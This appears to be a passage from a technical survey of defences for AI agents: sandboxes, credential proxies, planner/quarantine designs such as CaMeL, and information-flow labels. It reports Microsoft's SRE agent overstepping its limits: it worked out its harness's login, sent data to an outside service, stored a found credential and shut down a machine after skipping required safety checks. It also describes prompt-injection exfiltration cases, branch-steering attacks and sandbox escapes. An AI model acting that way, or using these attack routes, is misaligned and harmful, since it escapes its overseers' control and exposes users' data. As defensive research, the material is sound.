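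Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe ones. It also passed 2,554 of 2,556 checks against known correct actions. To test whether separating the four sources mattered, they merged them into one trusted category. The checker then accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have rejected, or 94%. This is good evidence that the separation helps block unsafe events. The results are weaker evidence of how IntentCap would perform against a determined attacker, because recorded events cannot respond to the defence, and Zheng and colleagues leave attacks on the labelling and the leases to future work.

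Strict ownership also brings back the problem with the invoice. The account number comes from an email, and in IntentCap an email can't authorise where money is sent. The payment would presumably fail unless the user had named the account or explicitly authorised the agent to take the number from that invoice.

### Checking a formal policy against a plain request

Each of these systems depends on a formal policy that matches what someone meant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines the ideal as a policy that allows exactly what the natural-language request or rule would allow in every situation the system could reach. No program can check this directly, because the request or rule is ambiguous, so the paper divides the task into three open problems: grounding, checkability and synthesis.

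Grounding means connecting the words in *N*, such as "sensitive", to things that the software can identify. In an example from *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a musician wants only her band members and the producer to be able to download tracks from her new album. Representing the band with a user role, "band member", would let members of any band on the service download the album. The correct version links each track to its album, the album to a band and the band to its members. No later check would reveal the mistake, because every check would use the same faulty definition.

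Checkability concerns how to make the comparison between *N* and *P* reliable enough to be worth something. AutoCedar breaks the requirements into small conditions and shows each one to a reviewer, who may be a person or another model, beside the sentence it came from. From the approved conditions it calculates a floor *L*, the requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling *U*, the most that it may allow. A model then writes the policy, and a solver checks that

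*L* ⊆ *A*(*P*) ⊆ *U*.

If the check fails, the solver can often give a specific request as a counterexample. When Vatsa and colleagues removed a rule against downloading tracks before their release, the solver found that the album's producer could now download an unreleased track. The model receives the counterexample and tries again, but it can't change the floor or the ceiling to make the check pass.

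On 200 test cases with a known correct policy, AutoCedar produced an exactly equivalent policy in 178 (89%), while the same model writing the policy directly did so in 132 (66%). AutoCedar returned a policy in 197 cases, so 19 policies passed all of its checks but still differed from the correct one. The solver had verified that each of these policies matched its target, but the target did not match the original requirement.

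The third problem, synthesis, is to build a translator with a known limit on how far *P* can depart from *N*. An average score doesn't provide that limit, because a system that is right in 89% of test cases may be wrong about the next request, and the user can't tell how wrong. The translator also has to handle changes to the request. AutoCedar records which sentence led to each condition, so a correction sends only the affected conditions back for review. The solver then checks the new policy against the whole revised target. That kind of review is practical for rules that an organisation will use for years, but probably not for someone who has just asked an assistant to pay a bill.

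## Sandboxes, virtual machines and network limits

A rule about tool calls works only if its author knows what each call can do, which is hardest to know for the tool that runs commands. One permitted command can start a script, the script can start other programs, and the harness checks none of them. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that attackers often reach a restricted tool this way, through an approved one.

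A sandbox avoids this problem because its limits apply to every program inside it, including scripts that nobody has read.

### Kernels, containers and virtual machines

Programs use the disk and the network by sending requests, known as system calls, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. In a process sandbox, the kernel blocks some of these requests from a program and from every program it starts. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, or bubblewrap, a Linux tool. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation, commands can by default write only inside the current project folder, but they can read the whole computer except for certain denied directories. If a script tries to change the file that runs whenever the user opens a command line, the kernel returns an error.

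Claude Code's sandbox leaves some gaps by default. If the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed, unless an administrator has changed that setting. The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead.

A deeper weakness of a process sandbox is that the confined program still makes system calls to the host's kernel. A flaw in any call the sandbox allows could let the program escape. Containers, which give a program its own view of files, processes and networks, normally share the host's kernel too. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) notes that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape.

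gVisor, an open-source sandbox, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and has its own implementation of Linux's system calls. If a confined program asks for its process number, the Sentry looks up the answer in its own table and the host never receives the request. The Sentry can make only a small set of system calls itself. To break out, according to gVisor's security introduction, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code.

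This reduces compatibility, because programs can't use kernel features that the Sentry lacks, and it slows programs that make many system calls. The slowdown may matter little for agents, which spend much of their time waiting for the model. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, puts gVisor's delay at 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection, compared with 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for the model's response.

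A virtual machine has its own complete operating system, including a kernel. A program that takes over this kernel must still break the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host. The extra kernel takes time to start, and the virtual machine needs its own memory. MicroVMs reduce both the startup time and the memory use by stripping the inner system down to a minimum. Prasakis (2026) points out in *SideKernel* that Amazon's cloud runs customers' code in microVMs.

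These designs can't be ranked by name alone. gVisor's *Security Model* explains that the code that simulates hardware for a virtual machine can be more complex than a simple system call, and that exploits of it carry the same risks. A sandbox also protects only if people use it. In Prasakis's informal survey of 68 coding-agent users, fewer than 40% ran their agents in one.

### Openings for files and network traffic

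An agent needs some access outside its sandbox to be useful. The host can give it files by mounting a folder, which makes the folder appear inside the sandbox. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without permission to delete. Anthropic warns that the software must follow symbolic links, which are files that point to another location, before it checks whether a path is allowed. Otherwise, a link inside an approved folder could give access to files elsewhere on the host.

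Claude Code's sandbox has a single opening for network traffic. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes it as a local channel to a proxy, a program that forwards traffic. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks the requested server's name against a list of approved domains. This is a form of egress control, which limits where programs in a confined environment can send data. The standard proxy doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it relies on the server name that the confined program supplies. Anthropic warns that a program might be able to disguise its real destination, and lets organisations substitute a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

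File and network limits protect each other. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any private key it can read. Without file limits, it could alter a system file to gain network access.

### Microsoft's SRE agent and its credentials

Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering.) In *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (2026), Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe four failures that led them to redesign it. None of them involved an attacker:

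- When its access token for GitHub expired, the agent read the harness's source code and worked out the login procedure. It then asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens to its own disk.
- Asked to interpret a screenshot, the agent had no tool for viewing images. It sent the test image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
- The agent found a credential in a customer's code and quoted it in its findings. It also saved the credential to memory, with a note never to use it.
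- The agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut a machine down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one.

In the original design, the harness, its credentials and the code written by the model all shared one machine. Microsoft moved the model's code and tools into a separate microVM for each agent and kept the harness outside. The agent can still install packages and run programs inside its microVM, but it can't read or alter the harness that governs it. The network boundary blocks outgoing connections by default, so if the agent tried to use the text-recognition service again, the connection would fail.

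Tools such as Git still have to log in. A list of approved destinations does little to protect a stolen GitHub token, because the agent needs access to GitHub and a thief would use the token there too. Microsoft therefore gives each tool an opaque handle in place of the real credential. When the tool makes a request, a proxy outside the microVM checks the handle and adds a short-lived credential. Each handle works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation, so a handle issued for updating one repository can't be used to update another.

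Suppose an attacker plants an instruction for the agent to print every credential it can find. In the old design, the output could include a working token, whereas in the new one it could include only a handle that does not work outside the proxy. Because the token never enters the sandbox, it cannot leak from there, even by a route that nobody has thought of.

In *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, NVIDIA's security testers report that strict network limits slowed them down and stopped them from sending credentials directly out of the sandbox. But they could often still persuade the agent, over several messages, to reveal the credentials in the chat, which had to stay open for the agent to do its job.

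Anthropic also keeps credentials outside the sandbox in Managed Agents, its hosted service for long-running agents. For many tools, a proxy fetches the login token from a vault and makes the call, so neither the sandbox nor the harness holds the token. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues against putting tokens with narrow permissions in the sandbox instead, because that relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and the assumption may fail as models improve. Moving the harness out of the container also let sessions begin before a container was ready, which cut the median wait for the first output by roughly 60%.

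Keeping the credential outside the sandbox doesn't prevent the agent from misusing the access that credential provides. An agent with a valid handle can still upload broken code to the right repository, and Microsoft's agent had authority over the machine it wrongly shut down. Secrets can also enter the sandbox as ordinary data, for example when a log or configuration file contains a password. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets before the model reads them, but it can remove only those it detects.

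Microsoft also reports that an action it had blocked in one tool remained possible through another channel that bypassed the check. This was a failure of complete mediation, and Microsoft has closed the gap. Its documentation for the product lists three network modes, with "Unrestricted" as the default, though Microsoft recommends that mode only for short-term testing without sensitive data. A customer who leaves that setting alone doesn't get the blocked-by-default network that Mehta and Agarwal describe.

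### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it confines each of its three main agent products differently, based partly on how well the typical user can judge what the agent is about to do.

| Product | Where commands run | What a hijacked agent could damage | Overhead | Reliance on the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | A temporary container | Starting a container | None |
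| Claude Code | Process sandbox on the user's computer | The project folder | Low | Must understand commands |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | The mounted folders | Starting a full virtual machine | None for individual commands |

The container for claude.ai lasts for one session and has no access to the user's files. This limits both the possible damage and the work Claude can do. Claude Code needs a developer's files and tools, so it runs on the developer's computer. It originally asked for approval before every write, command or network connection, but a sandbox later removed most of those requests. Cowork is for people who may not be able to read a command, so Anthropic gave it a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgement.

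The table follows Anthropic's own comparison, which measures damage mainly by what the agent can change. An agent can also leak files that it can't change. For example, Claude Code's commands can change only the project folder by default, but they can read most of the computer.

Cowork's design has also become less strict. The whole agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant it an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop onto the user's computer and kept running code inside the virtual machine. It considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still confines that code. However, the trusted computing base has grown, because the virtual machine no longer limits what a bug in the loop can affect.

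### When the user pastes the attack

In Anthropic's phishing test, Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Defences in the model had nothing to detect because the user had pasted in the request. Asking the user for approval would probably not have helped much either, because the attacker had already persuaded them.

Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network connections could have stopped the leak. A file rule would have kept commands from opening the credentials file, and a network rule would have blocked the connection to the attacker's server.

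Claude Code's default settings provide only part of this protection. A command can read the credentials folder unless it is among the denied directories. When a command tries to contact a new domain, Claude Code asks the user for approval, but in this case the user has just pasted in the attacker's instructions. Administrators can instead use a setting that blocks every unapproved domain without asking. In Cowork, commands run in response to the same prompt would have no credentials file to read unless the user had mounted its folder.

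After the test, researchers shared the prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack, and someone noticed that some of the company's agents read Slack. The researchers then added distinctive text to the thread so they could tell if an agent picked it up.

### Data leaving through an approved domain

Two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how to get files past its network limits. The security firm hid instructions in a document, along with the key to an attacker's Anthropic account. When Claude read the document, it uploaded the user's files to that account. Cowork's network proxy allowed the upload because the destination was Anthropic's own server, which Cowork has to contact to work. PromptArmor says that the underlying flaw was known before the launch and that Anthropic had not fixed it.

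Every part of the sandbox had worked as designed. Anthropic had treated its approved domains as safe destinations, but it now regards approving a domain as allowing every function available there. Approving Anthropic's domain had allowed files to be uploaded to anyone's Anthropic account. Claude Code's documentation gives a similar warning about approving all of github.com.

Anthropic added a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that decrypts traffic to the company's own service. This proxy accepts only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects a request made with the attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make the server fetch data on the agent's behalf. The check has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

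The fix closes this leak for one domain, but any other approved service that accepts uploads could have the same problem. Microsoft's handles address it more generally by restricting each login to a particular destination and operation, though someone has to specify those restrictions for each service. If an attacker takes over the virtual machine, a proxy inside it is presumably easier to tamper with than one outside.

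### Files that act outside the sandbox

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. Suppose a developer downloads a project to review someone's changes. The project's settings file can contain a hook, a command that runs automatically. Claude Code read this file as it started, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder, so an attacker's hook could run without consent. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads a project's settings.

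A file written by an agent in a sandbox can also have effects outside the sandbox after the agent has finished. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) summarises research by Pillar Security in which a coding agent never left its sandbox but wrote a file in the project folder, and a trusted program outside later ran a command from that file. The sandbox had correctly allowed the write, but the outside program ran without the sandbox's limits and treated the file as safe.

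A mounted folder therefore needs rules about more than its location. NVIDIA recommends preventing agents from changing configuration files anywhere, even inside the project and even with the user's approval. This would cover the best-known cases, but not ordinary code that the agent writes and a developer later runs outside the sandbox. Producing such code is often the reason for using a coding agent.

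### Security monitoring and isolation

Companies often install software that monitors their computers for signs of an attack. On a computer running Cowork, this software can detect the virtual machine but can't inspect the programs inside it, because the isolation that contains Claude also blocks the monitoring. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

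A system can recover some of this visibility by recording what crosses its boundary. According to Microsoft's security documentation, Azure SRE Agent logs the web address, duration and result of every outgoing tool call and sends these records to the customer's monitoring service. Such a log would show a connection to an unfamiliar server, but a leak through an approved service could still look like a routine request.

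### Whether standard components are safer

Anthropic advises developers to be wary of custom components, because the standard isolation tools in its products worked and its own additions failed. Anthropic is describing its own systems, though in unusual detail. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, praised the account because sandbox products seldom have documentation thorough enough for outsiders to judge them.

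Later reports of flaws in custom parts fit the same pattern. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) describes weaknesses in the Windows service that controls Cowork's virtual machine. Researchers used them to gain full control inside the virtual machine and remove its network limits. Anthropic does not consider this a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the user's computer. Smalley's *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (2026) reports that researchers found a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product for running code in isolation. The flaw could let an agent send data to unapproved destinations.

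Standard components also need the right configuration. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models could often escape from containers deliberately given known weaknesses. Claude Mythos Preview eventually reached the top of the paper's benchmark. *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests in which agents escaped from badly configured containers but never from hardened ones, with or without gVisor. The security company Escape sponsored that article, and failed attempts don't prove that escape is impossible.

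Other evidence counts against Anthropic's claim as a general rule. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reported an escape through a previously unknown flaw in Linux, which is among the most heavily tested software in the world. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that researchers had shown Cowork reaching off-limits files on a Mac, and that Anthropic had only partially mitigated the problem. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview found a flaw in a hypervisor already in commercial use. The flaw let a program inside the virtual machine write to the host's memory, but the model could not turn it into a working escape.

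The usual argument for standard components is that they have survived years of attacks. That record is weaker evidence of security when a model can search old code for flaws quickly and cheaply. It is still a reason to choose gVisor over a filter that a product team wrote last month, since the model can search the new filter too. But it is now harder to justify relying on a single boundary, however well tested, or delaying security updates.

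Standard components also perform a simpler task. A hypervisor enforces much the same separation for every customer, so thousands of companies can test the same code. Cowork's proxy had to distinguish uploads to the user's account from uploads to someone else's, which no hypervisor or system-call filter could have done. A developer can replace a home-made container with gVisor, but still has to write the rules about accounts, recipients and uploads.

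## Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Permission rules and sandboxes limit what an agent can do. Within those limits, a planted instruction can still determine what the agent does next, because the model usually chooses each tool call after reading the result of the last one. In some designs, the system instead chooses the sequence of actions from the user's request alone, before it reads any untrusted text. A malicious email can then change the values that pass through the plan but can't add a step.

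### A planner that never reads the mail

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant into two language models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model takes instructions from the user, plans the work, and can request tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison assumes that it could misbehave at any moment. The controller runs the tools and stores their results in named variables.

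Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email:

1. The planner requests the latest email and asks the controller to store it as $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planner.
3. The planner asks for a summary of $VAR1 from the quarantined model.
4. The controller replaces the variable's name with the email's text, runs the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2. It tells the planner only that the summary is ready.
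5. The planner asks the controller to display $VAR2 to the user.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may well try to follow it, but it can only produce a strange summary. Neither the instruction nor the summary ever reaches the planner.

Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is in the set and pass it to the planner. An attacker might cause the wrong choice but couldn't get their own text to the planner this way.

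Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that exposes the planner to untrusted text undoes the protection. It also fails if the user pastes in an attacker's instructions, because the planner treats the user's input as trusted. A summary of untrusted text could also persuade the user to copy private data into a malicious website.

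### Sending Bob the document he asked for

In 2025, the Google DeepMind researchers who designed CaMeL pointed out another weakness. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) reproduces their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and explains that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The planner can write the full plan without seeing the notes: find them, have the quarantined model extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it.

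Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes that gives a new address for Bob. The quarantined model returns that address, and the last step sends the document to the attacker, even though every step runs in the planned order. The attacker could also change the document's name so that Bob receives a different file.

The plan fixes the program's control flow, meaning which operations run and in what order. Security researchers call this protection control-flow integrity. The values that pass between those operations, including Bob's address, make up the data flow, which the dual-model pattern leaves open to attack.

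### How CaMeL checks each call

CaMeL's planner turns the user's request into a program written in a restricted version of Python. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

```
notes    = get_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes)
filename = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
document = fetch_file(filename)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
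```

CaMeL runs the program with its own interpreter, which tags each value with its source and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. In this case, the address and the filename both come from the notes. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. This is a form of information-flow control, which Microsoft's FIDES applies with formal labels.

The policy might always allow the program to read the notes but let it send email only to a trusted recipient. An address taken from notes that other people can edit doesn't become trusted just because the quarantined model extracted it. If the address matches one the user already trusts, the program can send the email. Otherwise, CaMeL can ask the user to approve the email.

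This check catches the attacker's address, but it would also catch Bob's real one if the user had never listed it, since both come from the same notes. A changed filename is harder to catch. A policy that checked only the recipient would miss it. One that also checked whether Bob may read the document would stop a confidential file, but not an outdated draft he is allowed to see.

The division of labour also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it. The company that runs the planner would then never see the notes.

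*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the choice of Python because some of its features, such as errors that redirect a program, make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds a check of the whole plan, which can reject an unsafe order of steps before the agent makes any tool calls. A plan that passes can still fail CaMeL's own checks later, because some of the relevant facts are known only at run time.

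The policies block a lot of legitimate work. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies on. The paper's own agent completed about twice as many, roughly matching CaMeL without policies. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark, where none of 629 attacks succeeded. However, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. Both papers promote rival designs, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the test, so CaMeL might do better if its designers ran it. Still, both papers found that CaMeL's security greatly reduces the number of tasks it completes. CaMeL's designers also acknowledge that users must write and maintain the policies, and that people who receive too many approval requests may stop reading them.

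### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, consider it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend building agents for particular jobs instead. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to apply it:

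| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Showing the model the results of its actions | Cause the wrong choice from a fixed list |
| Plan, then execute | Letting tool results change the choice of actions | Alter the text of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | Letting one document affect how a model reads another | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
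| Dual model | Showing untrusted text to the planner | Control what the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | Departing from a program written in advance | Alter the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Keeping the user's wording when the model writes its reply | Distort the query or summary made from that wording |

CaMeL is an example of the "code, then execute" pattern. Another pattern, map-reduce, suits an assistant that has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and can answer only yes or no. An attacker can still get a malicious file sent to accounts, but could have done the same with a fake invoice.

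Context minimisation is the only one of the six aimed mainly at attacks in the user's own prompt. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a huge discount, the system converts the request into a database query, then deletes the customer's words before the model writes the quote.

A fixed plan can still do damage if its steps are powerful enough. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Planted text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. In their email example, a hidden instruction in a message could make the assistant encode private information in its reply using invisible characters.

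The safest design for coding agents in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* has a quarantined model convert outside documentation into a strictly formatted description, for example with method names of at most 30 characters. The coding agent then loses the explanations and examples that make documentation useful. Willison (2025), in a blog post of the same name, doubts that even this is safe, because an attacker might fit a harmful suggestion into a method's name.

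### When a planned step fails

Fixed plans can also fail even when there is no attacker. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot them. Its plan uses a web address that the service has retired, so the server returns an HTTP 410 ("Gone") error. To finish, the agent would have to read the new documentation, switch to the replacement address and change how it interprets the data. An agent that can't revise its plan may repeat the failed request.

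In the second example, a developer asks a coding agent to run a project's tests and fix any that fail. The outline is easy to plan, but each result determines the next step. A loop that runs once too often might need a one-line correction, while two processes that interfere with each other might require restructuring the program. Each repair can also expose a new failure, so the agent has to rerun the tests before deciding what to do next.

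### Branches written in advance

A planner can prepare for some problems by writing conditional steps, such as looking up the documentation if a request fails. This might be enough for the sales chart, but Xiang and colleagues argue that no planner could list every error that might come up during debugging.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested how much a plan can handle with branches written in advance. They applied CaMeL's approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Their planner never sees the screen. It writes a program in which quarantined models describe the screen and check the description against an expectation, such as "a cookie banner is visible". The program then runs the branch that the planner wrote for that result.

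The resulting plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo tasks. Roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used. In the best-known result, the system kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure counts a task as complete if any of five separately written plans succeeded, which happened in 62 of 109 tasks. The first plan succeeded in only 31. This is still respectable for a planner working without live feedback, and Foerster and colleagues conclude that computer tasks depend less on such feedback than they seem to.

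Branches in a plan also give an attacker some influence over what the agent does. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, explains that untrusted data can determine which planned branch runs but can't create a new one. Foerster and colleagues use the term "branch steering" for an attack that exploits this. For instance, a web page might show a fake cookie notice, so that the agent's routine step for closing such notices takes it to a malicious site.

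Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, found that 65 of 74 such attacks succeeded against the branching planner, compared with 67 against an ordinary agent that chose each action as it went. The fixed plan therefore provided almost no protection against these attacks. Foerster and colleagues had left out CaMeL's policies because the same click can open a preview or send a payment, depending on what is on the screen.

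Zingrillo and colleagues built COBRA to restore that protection. It gives each branch its own limits before the agent sees any untrusted content. The limits specify which websites the branch may contact and, where an approved description of the site exists, which operations and values it may use. Software then checks the network requests that the agent's clicks produce. None of 199 attacks succeeded, and COBRA blocked legitimate actions in four of 138 harmless runs.

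However, a model writes these limits. When Zingrillo and colleagues compared them with the correct limits in 30 cases, one set was too strict and another too loose. COBRA also can't enforce limits on values that never appear in a network request, such as the total price displayed on a shop's page when the checkout request lists only product numbers.

Agents also still complete fewer tasks when they plan without seeing the screen. On a separate set of 361 computer tasks, with up to five attempts at each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51% as an ordinary agent and 39% when it did both the planning and the screen reading in COBRA.

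### AgentDyn's less predictable tasks

AgentDojo hardly tests replanning, since only 6 of its 97 tasks require a change of plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to pay the bill in a named file, which already implies both steps, reading the file and sending the money.

Their own benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life. The tasks average 7.1 steps, twice as many as AgentDojo's. Every task requires the agent to replan and includes a helpful instruction from an outside source. For example, a bank might refuse a payment over $500 until the agent enters a one-time code from an email, or GitHub might reject an upload with an instruction to download the latest version first.

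Li and colleagues tested four defences that restrict an agent's plan or tools, including CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT. Progent is the permission system that updates its policy as the agent works. DRIFT starts with a plan but has a model decide whether to allow departures from it.

| Defence | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: attacks succeeded | Claude Sonnet 4.5: tasks completed | Claude Sonnet 4.5: attacks succeeded |
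|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 71.7% | 0.9% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 28.3% | 0.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The completion rates are for runs without attacks. CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models tested, so its perfect security score means little. Li and colleagues attribute this to its fixed program. But *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark paper, left CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks. Li and colleagues also instructed the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, although CaMeL's design sometimes relies on it. This result is a fair warning about using the released code unchanged, but CaMeL might complete some of the tasks with suitable policies and a user to consult.

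With Claude Sonnet 4.5, only 0.9% of attacks succeeded even without a defence, so DRIFT and Progent added very little security while cutting the number of completed tasks by more than half. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their standard attacks are weak against newer models. However, an attack adapted to the benchmark's scenarios still succeeded only 3.0% of the time against the same undefended model. AgentDyn is therefore better evidence of how much the defences reduce task completion than of how much protection they add.

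It also tests the assumption, in the design-patterns paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, that an email assistant's choice of actions is very unlikely to depend on untrusted data. In one AgentDyn scenario, the user says that John has emailed about updating a GitHub repository and asks the agent to follow his instructions. No planner can list the steps until something has read John's email. The assumption is reasonable for an assistant that only answers questions and sends notices, but not for one that handles whatever arrives in the inbox.

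### Giving the planner limited feedback

Xiang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents have to replan, which lets untrusted results influence the plan again. Among other measures, they suggest having a model judge proposed changes without seeing the raw text behind them. Two designs from November 2026 limit how much information can reach the planner.

*Kaer* (2026), a design for multi-agent systems, builds on the idea behind Willison's exception for fixed categories. When a step fails, the agent can report only a condition from a list the developers wrote before deployment. If the list included "address retired", the billing agent could report the HTTP 410 error without passing on any text from the server. The planner could then add a step to consult the official documentation. Software rejects the repaired plan if it violates any policy, unless the user explicitly authorises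 an exception.

An attacker who controls the server can still report a false condition. If the list has *k* conditions and nothing else untrusted reaches the planner, one report can lead to at most *k* different plans (with any randomness in the model held fixed). After *n* reports, the attacker can choose among at most *kⁿ* courses of action, which is 512 for eight conditions and three reports.

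*Trident* (2026) sets budgets for this kind of influence. The system measures what the planner learns from untrusted data and limits the number of action sequences that an attacker can select. If the budgets are zero, the attacker can't change the sequence. The paper gives a computer-checked proof of these guarantees, which don't depend on any model behaving correctly. A sequence that the attacker can select could still be harmful, so each call also has to satisfy a policy.

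The failing tests are harder to handle this way. The planner can't write a repair just from the fact that a test failed, because the repair might depend on a line number, an unexpected value or a message in the log. It could write a loop in advance that runs the tests, has a quarantined model propose a patch from the log and the code, applies the patch in a sandbox, and repeats until the tests pass. No untrusted text would change that plan. However, an attacker who planted text in the log could influence the patch, and passing the tests wouldn't show that the patch was safe to run outside the sandbox.

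## Labelling data and checking where it flows

CaMeL's tags are one version of information-flow control, in which software labels data by trustworthiness and secrecy, passes the labels on to anything derived from the data, and blocks tool calls whose labels violate the policy. An agent using this technique can choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, rather than following a fixed plan, provided the software tracks everything the model has read.

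### Two scales and a rule for combining them

The integrity scale has two levels, trusted and untrusted. Data is untrusted if an attacker might have written any of it. The confidentiality scale also has two, public and secret. Each scale has an order, written ⊑, where *a* ⊑ *b* means that data with label *a* may flow to a place with label *b*:

trusted ⊑ untrusted  and  public ⊑ secret

Trusted text may go into an untrusted document, and a public fact may go into a secret file, but not the other way round. "Untrusted" is at the top of its scale because a higher label means more restrictions on how the data can be used.

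When software combines two pieces of data, the result gets their join, written ⊔, which is the lowest label that is at or above both. For example:

(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret)

A summary that draws on one untrusted sentence becomes untrusted, and one that draws on a secret figure becomes secret. The labels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a least upper bound, which is the label given to data that combines them, and a greatest lower bound. Denning set out the lattice model of information flow in 1976. The secrecy rule comes from Bell and LaPadula, and the matching rule for trust comes from Biba.

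Two levels of secrecy are too few for most offices, so a label can instead list the people who may read the data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article about adding labels to working products, gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to handle unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who isn't supposed to see the figures yet, has also written to Alex. Once the agent has read both emails, only people who could read both may read its reply:

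{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply. In this example, the label guards against an overly helpful model rather than an attacker.

Sets of writers combine by union, whereas sets of readers combine by intersection. If Priya could have written one email and Marco the other, either could have influenced a summary of both, so the summary's set of writers is {Priya, Marco}. A rule that accepts payment instructions only from Priya would reject that summary. As an agent reads more, its output can only gain possible writers and lose permitted readers.

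### How FIDES checks a tool call

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies these labels to agents. They begin with a basic planner, an ordinary agent loop with labels added. Suppose a user asks it to summarise this morning's mail and tell Priya when the review starts:

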